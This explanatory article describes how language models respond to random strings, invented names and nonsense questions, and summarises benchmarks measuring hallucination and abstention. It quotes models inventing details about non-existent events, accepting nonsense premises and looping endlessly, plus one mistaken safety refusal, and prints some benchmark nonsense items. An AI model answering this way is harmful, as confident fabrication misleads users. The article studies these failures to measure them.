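# How language models read unfamiliar or meaningless input as something they know, and why they seldom say they do not know

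## What counts as not knowing, and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes which pieces of text are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. This procedure usually produces a sensible answer to a sensible question. The model follows the same procedure when the question is gibberish or concerns something it never learned, and the reply can be just as fluent. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the input a hallucination.

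*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 language models on questions about things that do not exist. One question asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", a name that the researchers' software had assembled from parts of real event names. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, confidently answered that the crash happened in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, but then gave a doubtful account of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

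### Five kinds of input

A model can fail to know something in several ways, and the right reply is not the same in each.

Random characters are the plainest case of meaningless input, and an example of out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike anything in the training data. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sent models short strings that mixed symbols and fragments of many scripts, and searched for the prompts that set off extremely long or repetitive replies. After some repetitive reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave an appropriate reply, saying that the message looked garbled and asking what it meant. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced the words "I'm confused" and then thousands of tokens of attempted interpretation, including that the characters were commands in a programming language or a series of error codes.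 Eshra and colleagues picked these replies to illustrate the extremes, so the examples don't show how a typical model responds to a typical random string.

Misspelt or scrambled text can look almost as strange as meaningless text, but it has a meaning to recover, and a model that refused to interpret it would be less useful. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that models rebuild words with scrambled letters mainly from the form of the word, more than from the context around it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in a text with nonsense strings, leaving only word order, small grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". Models turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". From a longer passage altered in the same way, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the point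 that federal law in the United States overrides conflicting state law. It gave cigarettes as the example where the original had hearing-aid labels, but noted in brackets that some other regulated product might be meant. In a sports story, Gemini got the one-year, $12 million deal right but both football teams wrong, and it did not mark the teams as uncertain. The best reply to damaged text is a reconstruction that shows which parts are guesses.

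Invented words and names follow normal spelling and grammar but refer to nothing. *PhantomBench* contains more than 60,000 of them. For example, its software blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then puts the new word into a real term to get "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so "non-existent" strictly means that nobody seems to have written the name down. A model asked about entermolecule chemistry should say that it knows of no such field rather than supply a founder or a date.

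Invented phrases are a little harder to judge. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that Google's AI Overview, the automatic answer above its search results, explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as a saying that you can't trick someone a second time. This is a reasonable guess at what the words could mean, but the AI Overview mistakenly presented it as the meaning of an existing idiom.

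Some questions use only real words and still make no sense. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a set of 100 such questions. One of them, quoted in Ashita Orbis's *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, is a request to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration in database architectures". (The pylorus is the outlet of the stomach.) A good reply would plainly object to the premise. Arena, a site that compares language models, sorts the replies into clear pushback, partial recognition (the model notes a problem but answers anyway) and accepted nonsense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed back clearly on 91% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on 2%.

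The line between sense and nonsense is not sharp. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) distinguishes sentences that are merely odd from those that allow no interpretation at all. "The building bounced through the party" makes sense if someone came to a costume party dressed as a building, but no context makes sense of "Settling dog transparent." Olsen and Padó had two small models write a background story for each of 200 strange sentences, and people rated how much sense each sentence made on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose from about 3.9 without a story to about 5.3 with one, and the rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6. A model that objected to every odd sentence would therefore often be wrong, but the ability to find meaning in odd sentences can also lead a model to supply a meaning for a question that has none.

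The remaining kind is a real fact that the model never learned. The fact may be too recent, or so obscure that the training data hardly mention it. The training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, end in June 2024, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). When asked about such a fact, the model should say that it does not know, or look the fact up if it has a search tool, as the gpt-oss models can. Questions about unlearned facts and questions about invented names are both unfamiliar input, meaning input in a normal form that asks about something the model has not learned.

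Models treat invented concepts much like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer about invented concepts, rare real ones (at most 15 matches in the document collection) and common ones (at least 500). Across models and types of question, the rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common concepts. This is a reason to prefer "I have no information about this" to "this does not exist". The first answer is true of both invented and rare diseases, while the second could mislead a patient who has a rare one.

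### From prompt to answer

In gpt-oss-120b, for example, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, a rule-based step called tokenisation first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single bytes from a fixed set of 201,088. The model receives these tokens, not the letters in them. A few tokens are special markers that show where a message begins and ends and who wrote it, so the model receives a whole conversation as one long sequence.

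The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers learned in training. These lists pass through 36 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "crash" can reflect that "train" came before it. The second part works on each token's list separately. Each part uses the current numbers to compute a change, then adds that change to the list. This running list for each token is called the residual stream, and researchers examine it to find out how a model has interpreted an input.

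After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute one score for each of the 201,088 tokens. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software around the model then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), or it can sample, drawing at random so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. It appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the software picks a special stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. Many recent models, including gpt-oss, write out reasoning before the answer and produce it with the same loop.

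No step in this loop checks the text against the facts. *PatchLens*, a 2026 study of how to explain the inner workings of models to non-experts, includes a quiz question about why a chatbot without search tools cites a court case that does not exist. The correct answer is that it predicted likely text, just as it does when it produces true statements. The chatbot did not malfunction or retrieve a wrong entry from a store of facts.

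### A reply for every string

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a compact definition of a language model that brings out what follows for meaningless input. Write Σ for the set of tokens and Σ\* for the set of all finite strings of tokens. A language model is then a function

f : Σ\* → Distr(Σ\*)

where Distr(Σ\*) stands for the probability distributions over strings. The function is total, which means that it has a value for every input without exception. Many other programs work differently. A search in a database can come back with no rows, and a compiler stops with an error message when the code breaks the rules of the language. A language model has no such outcome. Random characters go in, and a probability distribution over replies comes out, just as for a question about the capital of France. (A chat service may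 turn away a prompt that is too long or that a filter has flagged, but those checks sit outside the model.)

"I don't know" is therefore one more string in Σ\*, and the user sees it only if it is probable enough compared with other replies. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives "I" a probability of 0.10 as the first word of its reply, "don't" 0.50 after that, and "know" 0.80 after that. The probability that the reply begins "I don't know" is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04. Other phrasings, such as "There is no record of" or "Could you clarify", add to the total probability of a reply that doesn't give an answer. Replies that do give an answer often share an opening. If the question is about an imaginary train crash, each particular town may be very unlikely, but replies naming different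 towns can all begin with "The crash occurred in", and the probability of that opening is the sum of theirs. After that opening, a place name is by far the most likely continuation.

Early experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, show how much the prompt affects whether a model answers a nonsense question or rejects it. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that GPT-3 was asked "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" and gave a circular answer about ideas that are colourless and green. The question is a play on Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence without meaning. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, put a short introduction before the conversation, which said that the AI replies "yo be real" to nonsense and gave two examples. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions. The model itself had not changed, but the new text made a rejection a likely continuation.

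The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this prompt because people might also say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could expect them to answer. He changed the prompt to allow three replies: the answer, "yo be real" for nonsense, and "I don't know" for a meaningful question beyond GPT-3's knowledge.

### Three stages of training

Users today seldom need such an introduction, because training has already shifted the probabilities. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, 15 trillion tokens in the case of Meta's Llama 3.1, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue text of all kinds but converses badly. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, recalls that the public took no interest in GPT-3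 and was then astonished by ChatGPT, a fine-tuned version of it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on example prompts with target answers, and "I don't know" can be one of the targets. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models this way on coding, mathematics and science problems. All three stages work by changing probabilities, and none adds a separate part that checks questions and rejects some of them.

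### Abstention, confidence and calibration

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the reason lies in the question, the model or human values. A narrower definition is more useful for studying ignorance, so "abstention" here means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question makes no sense. Declining because an answer could do harm is classed separately, as a safety refusal.

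A refusal for lack of knowledge and a refusal for safety can look identical on the screen. To separate them, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of prompts. For example, both prompts in a pair might ask how to find someone's phone number, with a fictional target in one and a real, sensitive target in the other. In the six small models they examined, the two kinds of refusal shifted internal activity in similar but not identical directions. Models can also confuse the two. Eshra and colleagues show GPT-OSS-20B working through a garbled string that happened to contain a German word for sexual contacts. The model went back and forth over a rule about sexual content and finally gave a safety refusal, writing that it could not help, when it should have asked for clarification.

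A model should decide whether to abstain based on its confidence, which is the probability of being right that it states or that a researcher infers from its outputs. Stated confidence is generated text, and a high number does not make a reply correct, as *PatchLens* illustrates with the sentence "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin". Researchers can also estimate confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer.

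Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, and 54 of those answers are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 30%, and 12 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated, but 34 of its answers are wrong. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would give only 6 wrong answers, but it would also withhold 12 right ones. If it had instead claimed 90% confidence on all 100 questions, it would still have been right 66 times, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to withhold. For a question about the Delta Air train crash, every town is a wrong answer, so a calibrated model would have close to zero confidence in North Tarrytown.

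## How often models accept nonsense, by measurement

How often language models accept nonsense depends on the model, its release date, the kind of input and what researchers count as acceptance. By September 2026, the best models clearly rejected about 95% of the questions in one well-known test. GPT-5.5 chat, released earlier that year, clearly rejected about a third.

### Random strings

Random text is rare in ordinary use, so Eshra and colleagues generated their own, using the vectors that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, stores for its tokens. For each prompt, their software drew 200 random numbers and used a fixed calculation to convert them into 40 points among those vectors. It then replaced each point with the nearest token and joined the tokens into a string of mixed scripts and symbols, which the researchers sent to the models under test.

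One string resembled a tool-call marker, the special text a model outputs to make the surrounding software run something, such as a web search. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B first took the string for another language or encoding. It then identified the first part as a tool-call marker, repeated that marker for most of the next 15,000 tokens, and finished by offering to help with any question. The second reading had some basis, but nobody had asked for a tool.

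Other models found different familiar things in their strings. Mistral-7B wrote both sides of an imaginary conversation about the history of the United States. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning picked out the fragment "ForCanBeConverted" and repeated one sentence about it for almost 20,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B described its string as "encoded or ciphered text". It then repeated a Korean syllable thousands of times, and after that repeated a lion emoji until it reached the researchers' length limit.

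Several models identified the text as unreadable but still failed to act on it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote that it should ask for clarification, then discussed corrupted files and Japanese character encodings for another 19,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a good reply, saying that the text was hard to interpret and asking the user to send it again. It labelled this reply final, revised it, labelled it final again, and never stopped generating text.

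Eshra and colleagues chose these transcripts from the extremes, but they also estimated how often a reply reaches 20,000 tokens. For rare cases they used a search in rounds. They sent a model 1,000 random strings, kept the tenth that produced the longest replies, made variations on those strings, and repeated the process. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate. For Qwen3-14B, two rounds and a final share of 39.4% gave 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%. The results varied enormously between models:

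| Model | Replies reaching 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting | 0.03% |

These percentages apply only to strings made this way. Qwen3.5-9B's figure rose from 38.5% to 99.5% when Eshra and colleagues built the strings from its own token vectors instead of Qwen3-0.6B's. Claude's figure is also partly due to a safety filter outside the model, which blocked 73% of the random strings.

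Eshra and colleagues measured the length and repetition of replies, which shows how often models failed to stop but not how often they took a random string for something meaningful. A model can write 20,000 tokens about how unreadable a string is. It can also misread a string confidently in one line, and the typical reply from GPT-OSS-20B was only about 330 tokens long, including its reasoning.

### Invented sayings

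There is even less evidence on invented sayings. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reported in April 2025 that if you type any made-up phrase into Google followed by the word "meaning", the AI Overview explains it. He tried this with a phrase he had invented, "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". The AI Overview described it as a saying that means a well-intentioned or harmless person cannot stop a large, destructive event.

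The word "meaning" probably matters here. People normally add it when they have met a real expression and want it explained, so the query implies that the expression exists. As with the badger phrase that Engadget reported, the reply about the swan is a fair interpretation of the words but wrongly treats them as an existing saying. Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defended some of these explanations, although he thought that probably nobody had said the badger sentence before that month.

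None of these writers counted how often the AI Overview declined to explain a phrase, and people tend to share the funniest failures. The examples show that the behaviour existed in April 2025, but not how common it was then or whether Google's later models do the same.

### Nonsense questions

Tests with a fixed set of questions measure how often models accept nonsense. In UnknownBench, a benchmark from 2023, GPT-4 failed to refuse about 35% of the unanswerable questions. In BullshitBench, which is newer, the model has to tell the user what is wrong with the question, not just refuse to answer it.

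Peter Gostev, under the name petergpt, publishes the questions, replies and scores for *BullshitBench v2*. The original version had 55 general questions, and the second has 100, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to write them, such as naming a plausible framework that does not exist or applying a real mechanism where it cannot work.

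Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each reply. Each gives 2 points if the reply clearly pushes back, 1 if it partly recognizes the nonsense (Gostev calls this a "partial challenge"), and 0 if it accepts the nonsense. The benchmark averages the three scores.

In May 2026 Gostev added GPT-5.5 chat. It clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted the nonsense in 27. It did worse on the older set of 55, where the counts were 8, 20 and 27. The table below compares its result on the 100 questions with some that Arena reported for earlier models.

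| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% |

Newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48%, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. Larger models tend to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored far below the smaller Qwen 3.5. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to detect nonsense, and that size alone does not produce this ability. The rise from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this explanation, although Arena could only infer the effect of training from the scores.

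Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis on Ashita Orbis's website, compared 25 pairs of results in which the same model ran with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. It slightly helped Anthropic's models and slightly hurt OpenAI's. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of questioning the premise.

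The critique offers a different explanation, that the grading penalises long replies. In effect, the judges must decide whether a reply's answer outweighs its pushback. Reasoning made Claude's replies a little shorter and the other models' replies longer, and longer replies tended to lose points. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning opened by rejecting the question outright and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", proposed to build an answer from several psychological theories, and scored 0. The critique treats the second reply as showing deeper understanding, but the score of 0 seems right, because a user who is told that a question is magnificent is unlikely to conclude that it makes no sense.

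### How far to trust the BullshitBench scores

The critique's main objection is that the benchmark mixes up noticing nonsense with refusing to work with it. When asked to measure the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a company document, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term. It then defined the term and built a scoring system around it, and all three judges gave the response a 0.

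To find out how common this was, the critique's author searched the 3,242 replies graded as accepted nonsense for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" matched about 25%, but those words were more common in accepted nonsense than in clear pushback, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected the nonsense. Changing the scores of the 194 replies from 0 to 1 would raise the average for OpenAI's models from 0.769 to 0.782 and for Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The objection is sound in principle, but correcting for it hardly changes the ranking.

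The judges are another weakness. They did not all give the same grade on 30% of the replies, and Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.664, just below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Gemini almost never used the middle grade. GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI's models an average of 0.26 points more than the other two judges did. Since each judge supplies a third of the final score, this raised OpenAI's average by about 0.09 out of 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both a judge and the top-scoring model, but it graded Anthropic's models slightly more harshly than the other judges did. Bias of this size could change the order of two models with similar scores, but it could not produce the gap between 13% and 91%.

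The questions are also public, so a developer could train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting them with the rest of the web. Testing the model on a private set of similar questions would show whether this had happened. GPT-5.5 chat did worse on the older questions than on the newer ones. The opposite would be expected if it had memorised the older set, but the older questions may be harder.

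A more basic limitation is that every question in BullshitBench is nonsense, so a program that replied "that question makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark doesn't measure how often high-scoring models also reject odd but sensible questions.

### Why a refusal rate misleads

Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and it refuses 30. If it would have got all 30 wrong, its 70 answers are 50 right and 20 wrong. If it refuses 30 at random, its 70 answers are about 35 right and 35 wrong. In both cases, the refusal rate is 30% and the coverage, the share of questions the model answers, is 70%. But the selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is about 29% in the first case and 50% in the second.

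Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed a measure of how well a model chooses what to refuse. They call it the Refusal Index:

Refusal Index = Corr(Rank(rᵢ), Rank(wᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model refuses question i, and wᵢ is the probability that it would get the question wrong. The formula ranks the questions by each probability and computes the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation). The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

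A single run of a test shows whether the model refused a question, not how likely the refusal was. Pan and colleagues therefore test the model twice. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, and in the second they repeat the ones it refused and require an answer. This sorts the questions into four groups, by whether the model first refused or answered and whether its answer was right or wrong.

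The researchers estimate a correlation from the four counts by assuming that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to err. They assume that the pairs of scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the model refuses when the first score passes one threshold and errs when the second passes another. They then find the ρ that makes the four counts most probable and convert it with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

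In the example above, the random refusals give an index of 0, and the perfectly chosen ones give an index of 1. If the model would have got 24 of the 30 refused questions wrong, the index would be about 0.6.

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to stay the same when a model merely becomes more cautious. They gave models different instructions about how readily to answer the short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, then compared the most and least cautious runs. Across five models, the index changed by an average of only 0.07 on a normalised scale. A common combined score, which averages the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, changed by 0.54. The 0.07 figure understates how much the index moved, because rises in some models cancelled falls in others. Ignoring direction, the average change was about 0.18, which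 is still about a third of the change in the combined score. For Gemma-3-12B, the index changed by 0.42.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions and found that high accuracy did not guarantee that a model chose well when to refuse. A model's family was a better predictor of this ability than its size. Models also became worse at choosing when to refuse if the prompt contained a text that lacked the answer.

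The Refusal Index does not work on nonsense questions alone. They have no right answer, so every forced answer is wrong and there is no variation in error to compare with the refusals. Pan and colleagues had this problem with questions that a supplied text could not answer, and solved it by adding an equal number of answerable ones. BullshitBench would need a similar mixture to show whether a model can tell nonsense from sensible questions or just tends to object to both.

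### Factual tests that score abstention

The largest regular comparison of this sort comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. The model has no search tool, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades the replies.

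The main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partly correct and a not attempted. A wrong answer therefore costs as much as a right one earns. The test also reports a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered slightly more questions correctly (39% against 36%) but had a hallucination rate of 81%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring, and note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

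The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to them instead of holding back. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, when it was new, had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of 43 is 37, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 of every 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so it was much more likely to hold back when it did not know.

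A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good either. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model of that size can't store many specialist facts, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra had the best main score in that ranking, 44.

Scores have since risen considerably, even though in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The gap between those figures implies that it answers about 12% wrongly. So in more than half of the 21% of cases where it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Its high score comes mainly from how much it knows. Google's Gemini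 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the same list, at 4%.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, so it can check whether models score higher on the public ones. BullshitBench doesn't allow this check. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. These results show no sign that developers gained much by training on the public questions.

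Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the benchmark tests how models handle missing knowledge, not nonsense. A model could learn to admit that it does not know the heating value of coal coke and still answer a meaningless question, such as how to calibrate a database's pyloric resonance.

### Meaning in apparent noise

Users sometimes need a model to look for meaning in strange text, such as when they paste in an old letter written in cipher and ask the model to decode it.

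OLMo-3-7B made a reasonable first guess when it described a random string as ciphered text, since the two look much alike to anyone without the key. A model that dismissed both as gibberish would be no help with a letter written in cipher. But a proposed solution to a cipher can be tested, because only the right key turns the whole letter into readable sentences. OLMo had no such result, and a good reply would have presented the cipher as a guess and asked where the text came from.

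## How tokenisation turns any string into familiar pieces

Before OLMo-3-7B could read a random string as a cipher, software had to cut the string into tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding to do this. Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation programs, which had trouble with rare words. The modern version can turn any string into tokens, so a model receives random characters in the same form as a sensible question.

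### How byte-pair encoding works

Developers run the method once, on a large collection of text, to build the vocabulary. The software starts with single characters as its tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most common pair into a new token, replaces that pair with it throughout the text, and counts again. Each round adds one token, and the process stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. The software also records the order of the merges.

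Suppose the whole collection consists of "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Commonest pair | Times it occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

In rounds 1 and 3, another pair was equally common, and the software used the one it found first. The vocabulary now has 14 tokens, which are the ten letters in the text and the four new combinations.

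The tokeniser splits new text into letters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" does not occur in the collection, but it becomes two sensible tokens, "low" and "est". The meaningless string "dlowtes" becomes "d", "low", "t" and "es". For the "low" in that string, the model looks up the same stored vector as for the real word. If training has linked that vector to prices or temperatures, that link applies here too, even though nobody meant the word "low".

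### No token for the unknown

Older language models often had a fixed list of whole words, and their software replaced any other word with a marker that meant "unknown". University of Washington lecture slides give the example "I am a fan of the Milky Way", in which the marker replaces "Milky" if that word is not on the list. The model lost the word but still received a signal that it was new.

Modern tokenisers usually start from bytes instead of letters. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any text. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (benathi, 2023) gives the example that the letter "a" takes one byte, the Japanese character "カ" three and a cat emoji four. These tokenisers don't need an "unknown" marker, so the model no longer receives the signal that the marker gave.

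UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026) and leerob, in *Tokenization*, give examples from GPT-4's tokeniser:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| perplexing | perplex, ing |
| Kannapolis (a city in North Carolina) | Kann, apolis |
| strawberry | str, aw, berry |
| soooo | so, ooo |
| craaaazy | cra, aa, azy |
| rrrracing | r, rr, r, acing |

The tokens for the stretched spelling "rrrracing" do not include "racing", and one of them, "acing", is a different word. Tokenisation splits text according to how often letter combinations occur, not what they mean. The splits also depend on the surrounding text. As leerob points out, "unbelievable" becomes "un", "belie" and "vable" at the start of a text, but is a single token after a space.

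Random letters go through the same procedure. They contain few common combinations, so the tokeniser cuts them into short pieces, or in the extreme into single characters or bytes, as Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes explain. Ordinary English needs far fewer tokens. Raschka's example, "This is some text", has 17 characters but only 4 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A long run of very short tokens is therefore a clue that a text is unusual. But a model has to learn to use this clue, and typos, rare surnames and languages that the tokeniser handles badly can also produce such runs.

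The vocabulary may explain some of what models find in random strings. Van Gilst's *Analyzing GPT-4 Tokens* used Llama 3 to sort GPT-4's tokens into categories and found that most were related to program code. A random handful of these tokens would look like fragments of code. This fits the tests by Eshra and colleagues, in which models looked for programming commands, error codes and character encodings in random strings. The match is only partial, because those strings came from a Qwen model's vocabulary, not GPT-4's.

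Cherepanova and Zou (2024) report a clearer case in *Talking Nonsense*. They gave Llama 2 7B, a 2023 chat model, a jumble of tokens that included "html", "To" and "@". It replied that the "code" was an attempt to put an image in an email. It called another jumble, which contained "October" and "abstract", a cryptic message and offered an interpretation.

### How early layers rebuild words

A model can do little with "rrrracing" unless it combines the pieces "r", "rr", "r" and "acing". *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama 2 7B puts such pieces back together.

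Researchers took words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, such as "cats", and cut them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last piece with the stored vectors for the whole vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest vector belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time. When they instead added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the closest vector belonged to the correctly spelt word about 40% of the time.

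The model seems to rebuild the word in two steps. In the first few layers, attention carries information from the word's earlier pieces to its last one. Then the second part of certain layers, which works on each token separately, adds something close to the vector of the whole word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the additions that matched the whole word. The share of words the model recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of additions at random made almost no difference.

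The rebuilt word also affects what the model can answer. Llama 2 7B named the right capital for 88% of countries when the researchers cut the country's name in two. After they removed the additions that carried the name, it was right for 41%, compared with 74% after random removals.

Besides the real words used in these experiments, the researchers made meaningless ones by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words while keeping each piece in a typical position, so that "ing" still came at the end. They then trained a simple classifier on the residual stream at the last token to tell the two groups apart. It did little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. So the model does come to represent words and non-words differently, even though the tokeniser doesn't label them.

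The classifier mistook "nonwith" and "quadruropic" for real words, and "Unitarianism" for gibberish. Some real words seem to have no complete internal form. In a separate test, Kaplan and colleagues copied the numbers at the last piece of a word into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. For about 23% of real words with several tokens, the model failed to repeat the word correctly whichever layer the numbers came from. A model that treated every failure to rebuild a word as a sign of nonsense would therefore reject many rare words. The 89% figure comes from the researchers' classifier, and they did not test whether Llama 2 uses the difference between real words and nonsense when it replies.

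### The same text in unusual pieces

A tokeniser always cuts a given text in the same way, but other cuts are possible. The word "cat" could be one token, two tokens ("c" and "at") or three single letters. Models almost never see these alternatives in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small chat models 20 English tests, cutting the questions at random into smaller pieces than usual. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. With single characters as tokens, the figures were 91%, 79% and 62%.

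Splitting text differently from how the tokeniser normally does can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama's tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 37% to 70%.

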